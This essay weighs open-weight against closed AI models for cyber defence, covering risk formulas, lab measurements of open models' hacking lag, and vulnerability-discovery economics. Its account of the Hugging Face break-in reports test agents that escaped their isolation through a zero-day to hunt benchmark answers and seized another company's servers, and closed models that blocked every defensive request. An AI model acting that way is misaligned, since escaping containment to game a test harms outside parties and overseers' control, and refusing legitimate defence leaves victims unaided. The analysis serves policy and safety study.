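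Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He wants to use the tests to determine whether open models carry extra risk, and he thinks testing would have to include China to be effective. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Passing them would therefore be weak grounds for releasing an open model, since the release can't be undone.

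Tests of a model also can't fully answer Amodei's question. They can measure how well it finds flaws or writes exploits, but whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how fast hospitals install patches and how many criminals adopt the model. Laboratory tests can't measure either.

In 2024, Bengio thought that open release plausibly did more good than harm to safety, because it let academics study systems that were not yet powerful enough to be catastrophic. He expected that as models improved, somebody would have to decide where to limit open release, and he wanted democratic governments to make that decision, not company executives.

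### Why a good average may not be enough

Suppose that an open model prevents 1,000 units of ordinary harm every year but also creates a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that does 100,000 units. The expected harm from attacks is 2,000 units a year, so on average the model does more harm than good. Yet the chance of ten years passing without such an attack is more than 80 per cent, and throughout that time open release would look beneficial on any count of thefts and repairs. If most of the harm comes from rare events, evidence about common ones is of little use for estimating the total.

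Bengio argued in 2023 that most people may be decent, but a few with violent or misguided intentions can do major harm if they get a dangerous enough technology. He answered the objection that society should ignore unlikely disasters by saying that the size of a harm matters as well as its probability. He also distinguished unlikely disasters from uncertain ones. If a disaster seems broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, he thinks the right response is to investigate it.

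He offered a rough formula for the danger from AI that outperforms people at a vast range of tasks. Readers estimate four probabilities:

- *p*₁, that within ten years people will know how to build such a system at a cost a midsize company could afford;
- *p*₂, that someone would then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal;
- *p*₃, that someone would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerous;
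- *p*₄, that existing defences would prevent a catastrophe anyway.

The risk is then about *p*₁ × [1 − (1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)] × (1 − *p*₄). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous uses occurs. With invented values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 for *p*₁ to *p*₄, the risk is 4.5 per cent. Better defences raise *p*₄, and raising it to 0.99 cuts the risk to 0.45 per cent. Limiting access lowers *p*₂ and *p*₃ instead.

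Bengio added that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much, which is true only if dangerous users are very rare. If each of a million users independently had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophe, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63 per cent. With 1,000 users, it would be 0.1 per cent. If each user had a one-in-100,000 chance, the same restriction would cut the chance of at least one attempt from near certainty to about 1 per cent, a roughly 100-fold reduction. Wider access also puts more strain on *p*₄, since the defences would have to hold against every attempt.

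Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and describes himself as neutral on open weights, doubts that a disaster would arrive without warning. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside governments is zero. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, and that the first deaths would bring a drastic government response. He expects the same of hacking, where billions of dollars in losses would lead to a ban on open weights long before the internet collapsed.

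The concern here, though, is the worst attack, and a median describes the typical one. Alexander thinks the best objection to his own argument is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might try one between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as well as more deadly. The ban he expects could stop new releases and make old models harder to obtain, but people who had already saved the model used in the first attack would still have it. The ban would therefore prevent a catastrophe only if that model were much weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe.

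The argument from rare disasters doesn't automatically favour restriction, because concentrating AI in a few hands could also end very badly. That was LeCun's greatest fear, and Bengio shares some of it. Bengio proposes making the companies building the most powerful systems accept outside representatives in their governance, and letting trusted researchers examine the models without being able to take copies. Whether these measures would restrain a very powerful company is at least as uncertain as whether open models would help defenders.

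### When the attacker is an AI

People also apply the good-AI argument to systems that act on their own, not just to AI tools used by people. They argue that if everyone had a highly capable AI, the good ones would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. Bengio replied in 2024 that an owner's goodwill may not guarantee the AI's good behaviour. Developers don't program most of a modern system's behaviour directly, and training can leave it with goals that nobody intended. So even if most owners mean well, their AIs may not be reliable defenders.

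The problem is worse when defenders all use copies of the same model. If training has left that model with a dangerous flaw, a million people's systems could all fail in the same circumstances. A million people who made mistakes independently would be a much safer defence.

Bengio therefore thinks that society probably needs AI that is safe and aligned, so that it reliably pursues what people intend, before it can count on AI for defence. He would restrict access only for superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe. In 2023 he agreed that once such systems were safe, a large and varied group of them with comparable abilities should help to counter a rogue one. His main fear was that someone would find a better algorithm and suddenly produce a system far ahead of all the others, in which case the number of weaker defenders might not matter. A rogue system could also choose a form of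 attack that strongly favours offence. His main example was a biological weapon, which human armies avoid partly because it could harm their own side, a risk that would not deter an AI.

The Hugging Face attack is a small real example of an AI attack that the system's owner didn't intend. Delangue told the UN Security Council that "we were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Both the attack and the defence are relevant to Bengio's objection. OpenAI's agents got outside their test despite the company's good intentions, and Hugging Face found AI useful even though nobody has solved alignment. An imperfect model can analyse logs under human supervision, but it would be much riskier to let one fight a more capable system with nobody able to check its work.

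The attack also did not begin with an outsider using an open model. The programmer who blogs as antirez, replying to a post by Amodei, calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks for this sort of reason. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading AI company, probably while it tests a new model, and keeping weights closed does not reduce that danger.

Alexander's argument about autonomous AI is more favourable to open models than Bengio's. He puts the best closed systems about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed systems were aligned, they could use those six months to warn people about the dangers of the next open models and help them prepare, and he thinks defence would still have the advantage afterwards. He also takes some comfort from the cost of training, because someone who downloads a model can use it but can't easily improve on it the way a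 leading company could.

But he also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. In that case, he argues, the big companies don't have the danger under control, so open-weight developers aren't ruining a safe situation. This leaves out the possibility that a company might contain a model fairly well without knowing how to align it, by monitoring it, limiting what it can reach and shutting it down when it misbehaves. People who download an open model don't have to do any of this.

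Even if the closed systems were aligned, people would still have to fix the problems those systems warned about. Alexander's argument holds only if six months is long enough for them to do so, including those who run vulnerable computers and have no access to the best closed models.

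## The case for giving defenders the strongest models first

A view between these two positions is that AI can protect society if defenders have better models than attackers, at least for a while. Its supporters don't expect to keep powerful models from criminals for ever. They favour restricted access, in which a developer gives a highly capable model only to vetted defenders at first, so that they can fix what they can before anyone else gets a similar one. Whether this works depends on how long the head start lasts and who gets it.

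### Why there is a head start

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why an ability tends to appear in a few places first and then spread. As chips get cheaper and developers find better training methods, the cost of training a model to a given level falls. More groups can then afford that level, which the researchers call the access effect. But everyone, including the biggest spenders, also gets more capability for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

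Suppose a model with a certain ability costs $100 million to train, and that cost halves every year. Three years later, a group with $12.5 million can train one. A company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $800 million at the start. The company stays ahead even though the old ability has spread.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that governments need to prepare for the time when others have them. But this lead doesn't protect anyone by itself. If attackers can use last year's model to break into a hospital's computers, a better model helps the hospital only if somebody uses it to secure those computers.

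Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to stop an ability from ever spreading is unrealistic and would push governments towards authoritarian controls. She would rather treat the spread as certain and use the time before it to prepare. Her argument therefore supports a delay much better than a permanent restriction.

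An open release can end the buffer suddenly, because nobody else then has to spend the $12.5 million. So the buffer for a given ability lasts roughly until somebody publishes the weights of a model with that ability.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for deliberately speeding up technologies that make defence easier, such as more secure software and better protection against disease. He called the approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "decentralised" as well as "defensive", because he also fears putting powerful AI under the control of a few. His argument therefore only partly supports restricted access. A company that picks which defenders may use its best model may help defence, but it also gains power over them. Secure software that anyone can install fits his idea better, since nobody has to decide who gets it.

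### How companies choose the defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an invitation-only programme for cyber defenders and organisations that operate critical infrastructure. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East says it has roughly 150 members, which Anthropic approves in consultation with the US government. Members get Mythos 5, which Yadav describes as the publicly available Fable 5 without its safety filters. They can therefore ask it to find and test flaws in their own software, while outsiders who ask Fable 5 to do the same may get a refusal.

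In a July 2026 statement, OpenAI (2026) encouraged defenders to apply for "trusted access" to its models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said another programme, Daybreak, would widen access and make safeguards less restrictive for cyber work.

Invitations make it hard for an impostor to get in, but they leave out anyone the company has not thought of. Applications can reach a small security team that nobody at OpenAI has heard of, if the team knows about the programme and can show it is genuine. The models stay closed under either system, so the developer can still cut off a member who abuses the access.

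### How far behind open models are

The head start is useful only if open-weight models stay behind the best closed ones for long enough. Several organisations have measured this lag in hacking ability by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, UK AISI measured the gap between open and closed models' cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The main tests were 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking encryption. A data analyst with little security training could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February,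 a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also tested whether models could independently carry out a long attack on simulated company networks. One network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best even when it was new.

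These results gave the range of four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The network result is less certain because AISI had only a few networks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure by another method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several sets of hacking tasks into one score, adjusted for how hard each task is. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.6, again a lag of about four months. Across all subjects, it was closest to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

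Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a newer open-weight model lagged further behind the best closed models. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For AI ability in general, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January.

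A test by the security company Irregular suggests a still longer lag for complicated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that, of 13 scenarios based on real incidents, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. Irregular saw closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

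| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined score from several sets of tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 scenarios with several stages | Roughly 8 months |

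The testers disagree partly about what counts as hacking. Open models look closest to closed ones on short, separate tasks and furthest behind on attacks that need a long chain of steps. The testers also looked at different models. GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2 but is compared with closed models that improved greatly in the spring, so a better open model can have a longer lag.

An open model can look much closer to the best closed models when a test counts partial progress than when it counts only complete successes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment could use only one benchmark for the overall cyber score, so Kimi K3's margin of error was wider than other models'. The benchmark has 41 tasks and gives marks for partial progress towards an exploit.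 Kimi K3 earned 32 per cent of the marks, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, which the best closed models achieved in about 20 of the tasks.

Luck can also lengthen the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark results, points out that the first model to pass a given score often got a lucky result on that test. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by chance.

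A more serious problem is that defenders want to know when open models will match today's best closed model, and these measurements only give the age of the closed model that today's open model can match. Between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. On CAISI's exploit-building test, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. The four-month lag for the older ability doesn't mean that open models will make the same jump in only four months, and AISI says its results can't predict whether they will.

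OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) that many other models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face. The company has a commercial interest in persuading people that such models are dangerous, but it also had detailed logs of what its own models had done.

The two government institutes compared models with their filters off, and CAISI tested the leading closed models without the outer layer of safeguards that ordinary customers face. The lag is therefore the head start of an organisation that has restricted access to models without those safeguards. An organisation that lacks this access could have almost no head start, because the public version of the best closed model may refuse security work, leaving the organisation to rely on the same open model that criminals use.

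### What defenders can do in that time

The value of a head start of a few months depends on how quickly owners repair flaws. If a new closed model can find a large set of flaws and owners repair half of those remaining every two months, a quarter will still be there after four months, when an open model can find the same flaws. About 9 per cent will be left after seven months, and about 3 per cent after ten. In general, if owners repair half the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share left after a lag of *L* months is 2^(−*L*/*h*).

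If owners repair half of the remaining flaws every six months, about 63 per cent of the original flaws remain after four months and 45 per cent after seven. Even the longer estimate of the lag is far too short for these owners.

A company that makes a web browser can search its own code, write fixes and send them to users within the window. A hospital may have a scanner that only the manufacturer is allowed to update, and in four months the hospital may only be able to disconnect it from the rest of the network. Much of the useful work needs no advanced AI. The hospital can install overdue updates, delete the accounts of people who have left and check that its backups work. AISI points to similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which urges organisations to get the basics right as well as to use AI for defence.

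A better closed model will probably arrive within months and find flaws that the last one missed, before defenders have finished repairing the earlier ones. If new models find flaws faster than owners can repair them, the backlog will grow with each head start.

Attacks also become cheaper when the window ends. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable older closed models. Defenders save money too, but lower prices let a gang target more victims on the same budget.

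Z.ai briefly restricted access to GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August 2026. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. KrASIA reported that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to these partners and to users whose identity it had verified. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers asked. The company presented the release as an "open shield" for defenders.

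Z.ai published the weights after two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's standing requirement that organisations register to use the models best at exploiting flaws. If owners repair half of their remaining flaws every two months, about 84 per cent would remain after a two-week delay. Members of the American programmes had those two weeks in addition to months with better models. Defenders who were in neither those programmes nor Z.ai's got no earlier access, though some will have benefited from fixes that others made.

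Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release, whatever safeguards it had added. Still, the company accepted that some defenders should get the model first, even if it gave them very little time. That decision is significant because Z.ai is committed to open weights and had strong commercial reasons to publish at once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

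The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the main evidence against restricted access, because the company could not use the best models when it needed them.

The incident began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and gave them no direct internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. According to OpenAI, agents stuck on those tasks got past the isolation, partly by exploiting a zero-day in another company's software, and searched for the answers online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers.

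On 10 July, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. By 12 July, the agents had administrator-level control over several groups of the company's servers. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate serious alerts from routine ones. It then had to work out what the intruder had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the company, recalled in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* that the closed models the team tried first blocked every request. Hugging Face did not at first say whose models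 they were, but Fortune (2026) later identified them as Anthropic's.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With AI to read the log, the team reconstructed the attack, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know who was behind the attack. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

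Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### What follows from the attack

Andrew Ng went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He thought that companies selling closed models had presented open models as the danger and their own guarded models as the defence, and that the opposite had now happened. He called this a clear example of why open models "make cyber defense easier and thus increase safety".

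Ng is right about the defence, so the episode supports the modest claim. It also counts against restricting access without considering how refusals harm the victims of an attack.

His conclusion about safety needs more support than that. The attacker was a closed model with reduced safeguards, inside the company that built it. The attack is good evidence that keeping weights closed doesn't make a model harmless, but it isn't evidence of how much harm criminals do with open models, since neither was involved. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could also shut the research model down and lock away its weights, which nobody could have done with every copy of a downloaded model.

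Ng also compares AI to a hammer, saying there is a limit to how safe either can be made, and argues that we should focus more on responsible use and less on restricting the tool. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, including clearly criminal ones. But encouraging responsible use works best when someone can see how the tool is used, which is a reason to prefer closed models.

If Hugging Face had been in a pre-approved access programme on 10 July, the filters might not have refused its requests. The incident didn't test this, and such a programme can relax some filters while leaving others in place. The approval would also have had to come before the attack. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber within days of learning that its own models were responsible, and began helping it to use OpenAI's models for defence. By then, Hugging Face had already started its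 investigation with an open model.

Even with approval to use a closed service, Hugging Face would have had to send an outside company a log that referred to its stolen credentials. If it had chosen OpenAI, the log would have gone to a company whose own network the agents were attacking that same week. A developer could avoid this privacy problem by letting trusted customers run a closed model on their own machines, but it would lose some of the monitoring that makes restricted access safer than open release.

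GLM-5.2 did the job even though it was about four months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Hugging Face needed a competent model that it could run privately and that would read attack code. A rule that delayed only models clearly ahead of every open one would have left GLM-5.2 available, so the incident is compatible with giving defenders the strongest models first. It is a much better argument against restricting models at GLM-5.2's level.

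Some governments might want to give defenders the strongest models first. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. The model therefore helps attackers as readily as defenders, provided the attackers don't state their purpose.

Delangue said in OpenAI's statement that the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Taken literally, this would not require open release, because a large enough restricted-access programme could provide it, though no existing programme comes close.

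### Who the programmes leave out

Yadav's main criticism of Glasswing is that nobody can list the next victims. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it might have held the answers to a test, which no committee choosing critical organisations would have predicted. He writes that Hugging Face fitted neither of the programme's categories and had only the public Fable 5 when it was attacked. OpenAI's later invitation helps Hugging Face but not the next organisation to be attacked.

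Yadav also points out that the programme reaches little of the developing world. Anthropic doesn't publish the list of members, and most organisations in poorer countries have no way to join. If attackers struck a hospital in Nairobi or a payments system in Jakarta, its defenders would have to use whatever tools were publicly available. He therefore advises most countries to base their national cyber defence on open models.

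That advice fits the investigation of an attack, where the victim has to examine its own records quickly. It fits less well when the danger is a flaw in widely used software. If a Glasswing member makes the operating system that the Nairobi hospital uses, the member can use Mythos 5 to find and repair a flaw, and the hospital can install the update without needing access to the model. But this doesn't help if the flaw is in a program that a local contractor wrote for that hospital alone, or if the hospital never installs the update.

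Open models also require resources that poor organisations lack. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on high-end graphics processors in the cloud, and in the comments on Hugging Face's account of the attack, a reader asked whether smaller victims without such hardware would be left exposed. Another replied that much cheaper equipment would do. Either way, a hospital with no security staff has nobody to set up the model or interpret its output. A national response team or a security company with access to a restricted model could do this for hundreds of such hospitals, which may be more practical than giving each its own account.

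Experts interviewed by Swissinfo disagree about which risk is worse. Andrei Kucharavy, who leads security for Switzerland's open model Apertus, thinks open models can narrow the gap between ordinary defenders and the few with access to systems like Mythos. He says the recent incidents came from closed laboratories and considers their lack of supervision the main problem. Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance considers open models largely beneficial for now but expects the risks to grow, especially if companies restrict their best models further and open ones take their place. If he is right, a programme that excludes too many honest users could partly undermine its own purpose by increasing demand for models that nobody can monitor.

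Admitting more defenders also makes it more likely that a criminal will gain access. If each member had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of letting a criminal use its account, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, a group of 150 would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one lapse a year. With 10,000 members, a lapse would be almost certain. It would be less serious than an open release, because the developer could notice the misuse and close the account, but the criminal might do a lot of damage first.

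Developers could reduce the risk by giving most members narrower permissions. A hospital might be allowed to analyse attack logs and check its own systems, while only a few specialist teams could build working exploits. But these permissions are hard to separate in practice for the reason Baloo gave, which is that a hospital with 500 unrepaired flaws may need much the same capability as those teams to decide which to fix first.

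## When wider access to the same tools favours defence

A head start eventually runs out, leaving attackers and defenders with much the same tools. Supporters of open release expect this to help defenders more, while critics expect it to help attackers more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) gives a reason to think that both could be right about the same software at different times.

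### Gaps first, then full coverage

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides in a conflict increase their investment by the same proportion. Suppose a country builds a wall along half of its border. An invader can go round it, so the wall is nearly useless. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications on its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had double the resources.

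Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, the attacker benefits first and the defenders benefit later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. An attacker can use any flaw that the defenders haven't found. When both sides find very few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so almost everything the attacker finds is usable. As both improve, the attacker at first collects more usable flaws. But a program has a finite number of flaws, and once the defenders have found nearly all of them, the attacker has little left to use.

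In their model, a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defenders find *D*. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. The model assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that nobody adds new flaws, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none remain.

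"The defenders" here means everyone with an interest in fixing the software. Counting them together supports the argument from numbers, at least for shared software. If ten organisations each find a random 20 per cent of the flaws in the same web server and share the fixes, together they will find about 89 per cent. A single gang with the same tools finds only 20 per cent, though gangs can also share or sell what they find.

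### An illustration with 1,000 flaws

Suppose a hypothetical program has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them, and defenders immediately fix everything they find. Attackers are then left with 1000*x*(1 − *x*) usable flaws. If 30 per cent of the flaws defenders find stay unfixed, attackers are left with 1000*x*(1 − 0.7*x*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers keep, with instant fixing | Attackers keep, with 30% of defenders' finds unfixed |
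|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10 | About 10 |
| 25% | About 188 | About 206 |
| 50% | 250 | 325 |
| 75% | About 188 | About 356 |
| 90% | 90 | 333 |
| 99% | About 10 | About 304 |

If defenders fix flaws instantly, going from 1 to 50 per cent gives attackers 25 times as many usable flaws, even though defenders have improved just as much. Going from 50 to 99 per cent removes nearly all of them. Shared tools would therefore seem to favour attackers during the first stage and defenders during the second. Baloo's forecast that attackers have the momentum now but defenders will gain more over five years would fit a world still near the middle of this range, where attackers have the most usable flaws.

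It is hard to tell where real software is on this curve because nobody knows how many flaws remain unfound. A model that finds 500 flaws in a browser may have found most of them or very few. So when a new model finds many more flaws than the last one, either attackers or defenders could be gaining.

Slow fixing nearly removes the fall in the second half of the curve. If defenders leave 30 per cent of the flaws they find unfixed, attackers can still use about 304 flaws when both sides find 99 per cent, roughly 30 times as many as with instant fixing. Even if both sides found every flaw, attackers could still use 300. If defenders fixed half or less of what they found, the curve would never fall, and any equal improvement in both sides' ability to find flaws would help attackers.

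Better models may help less with fixing flaws than with finding them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes suspected flaws cheap to produce, so the shortage becomes one of people to check reports, review repairs and ship them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws for $1 each, an engineer spends $100 of time checking each one, and 100 turn out to be real. Each confirmed flaw has cost $1,010. If the model becomes free to run, the cost falls only to $1,000, which still doesn't include the repair. Attackers also have to check what a model gives them and then build a working exploit, which can be harder than finding the flaw, but they can stop once they have one that works.

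A head start helps because defenders can reach the right-hand end of the curve while attackers are still in the middle. If attackers find 50 per cent of the flaws, and defenders find 90 per cent and immediately fix every flaw they find, attackers keep 50 flaws, compared with 250 if both find 50 per cent. When attackers reach 90 per cent, they have 90 usable flaws if defenders are still at 90 per cent, but only 9 if defenders have reached 99 per cent. If defenders don't fix 30 per cent of the flaws they find, the original head start leaves attackers with 185 flaws instead of 50, so much of its value depends on using it to make repairs.

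Defenders may also lose their lead if AI approaches a limit on how well anyone can do a task. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that defenders then have little or no advantage in performance, so the outcome depends on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence. For software flaws, the model suggests that this would help defenders if repairs were fast.

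### Whether finding flaws helps at all

At the left-hand end of the curve, defenders gain very little by looking for flaws. When each side finds 1 per cent, the defenders fix 10 flaws, but the attackers' expected total falls only from 10 to 9.9, because attackers would probably never have found the flaws that were fixed.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla made this argument about real software in his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He added that fixing a flaw usually means announcing it, which tells every attacker where to look before many users have updated. If nobody else would have found the flaw, keeping quiet would have been safer.

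He compared the expected costs. Let *C*ₚᵤᵦ be the cost of attacks after an announcement, *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ the extra cost of the secret attacks that come first if a criminal finds the flaw, and *p* the chance that a criminal does find it. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ.

If secret attacks would cost 25 units and public ones 100, *p* has to be above 80 per cent. Faster updates lower *C*ₚᵤᵦ and make announcing flaws more attractive, which is why Rescorla recommended more automatic updating.

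To estimate *p*, he tested whether the supply of flaws in a program was running out. He dated each of 1,391 flaws in a US government database by the first software version that contained it. Under assumptions that favoured finding flaws, half the supply disappeared in about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with no decline, and he found no sign that serious flaws ran out any faster. He admitted that the database was of poor quality, and he exempted research into finding flaws automatically from his criticism.

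Daniel Whelan (2004), replying on a security mailing list, compared this to bailing out a leaking ship, which may help even if the water level doesn't fall. The analogy fits software that keeps gaining new code. It works less well against Rescorla's analysis, because he asked whether individual releases, each with a fixed set of flaws, were getting safer.

A year later, Andy Ozment, a researcher at Cambridge, challenged the data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He traced each flaw in the operating system OpenBSD to the date when someone had added the faulty code. Two statistical models fitted the results and suggested that the supply of flaws was shrinking, although he accepted that other models might fit too. In a 2006 update, he and Stuart Schechter still found a decline, but it started later and was slower than he had thought.

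Ozment also looked for flaws that more than one person had found. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited outsiders with reporting 182 flaws, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7 per cent. He concluded that rediscovery was too common to ignore.

That figure would not satisfy Rescorla's formula on its own. With *p* at 7.7 per cent, secret attacks would have to do about 12 times as much damage as public ones before announcing a flaw was worthwhile. But the figure probably greatly underestimates *p*, because it counts only people who told Microsoft, and only during the months when the company was preparing a fix. A criminal might have years to find the same flaw. Rescorla wrote in a 2004 email that rediscovery was an open question that "hasn't received enough study". In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe judged that the most sophisticated analysis supported Rescorla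 but did not settle the question.

If thousands of people can run the same strong model on the same code, then when one of them finds a flaw, somebody else could easily find it the next day. That makes *p* much higher and leaving the flaw alone much riskier. Open release could therefore make defensive searching more worthwhile, partly because defenders would need it more.

### New code, shared finds and unequal flaws

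Real programs change constantly, and Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that both new features and repairs can add flaws. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a month and defenders remove 10 per cent of the existing ones each month. The total settles at 200, where additions and removals balance. If AI doubles the removal rate, the total falls to 100. If it also helps programmers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the total returns to 200.

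Andrew Lohn considered this possibility in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). According to Murphy and Stone, he expects AI to leave defenders with more products, and more complex ones, to protect, but he also thinks it may help them design products with fewer flaws. If defenders also check new code before release, as Saxe suggests, and find 90 per cent of its flaws, attackers only ever see two of the 20 new flaws each month. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run depends on defenders finding most flaws faster than programmers add them.

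The assumption that each side finds flaws independently is probably too pessimistic about defence. Suppose attackers and defenders each find 500 of the 1,000 flaws. If they search independently, the defenders miss 250 of the flaws the attackers find. If the defenders also find 80 per cent of the attackers' 500, they miss only 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that greater overlap favours defenders, and they thought automated tools might well produce more overlap than people searching in their own ways.

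This is one of the better theoretical arguments for open release, because two people who run the same model on the same program should often find the same flaws. The overlap would be smaller if attackers retrained the model, gave it different instructions or ran it for longer. Overlap also helps only if defenders fix the flaws quickly. If defenders have found all 500 flaws that attackers have found but left 30 per cent unfixed, attackers can still use 150.

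Counting flaws also treats them as equally valuable, though they aren't. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for zero-days that work on iPhones, while many flaws are useless to attackers. Ten remaining flaws could therefore do more damage than 250, if one of the ten gives remote control of every phone. Some attacks also need several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. If an attack needs four particular flaws and defenders have an independent 50 per cent chance of fixing each one, all four survive only about 6 per cent of the time. Partial coverage therefore helps more against such attacks than the model implies.

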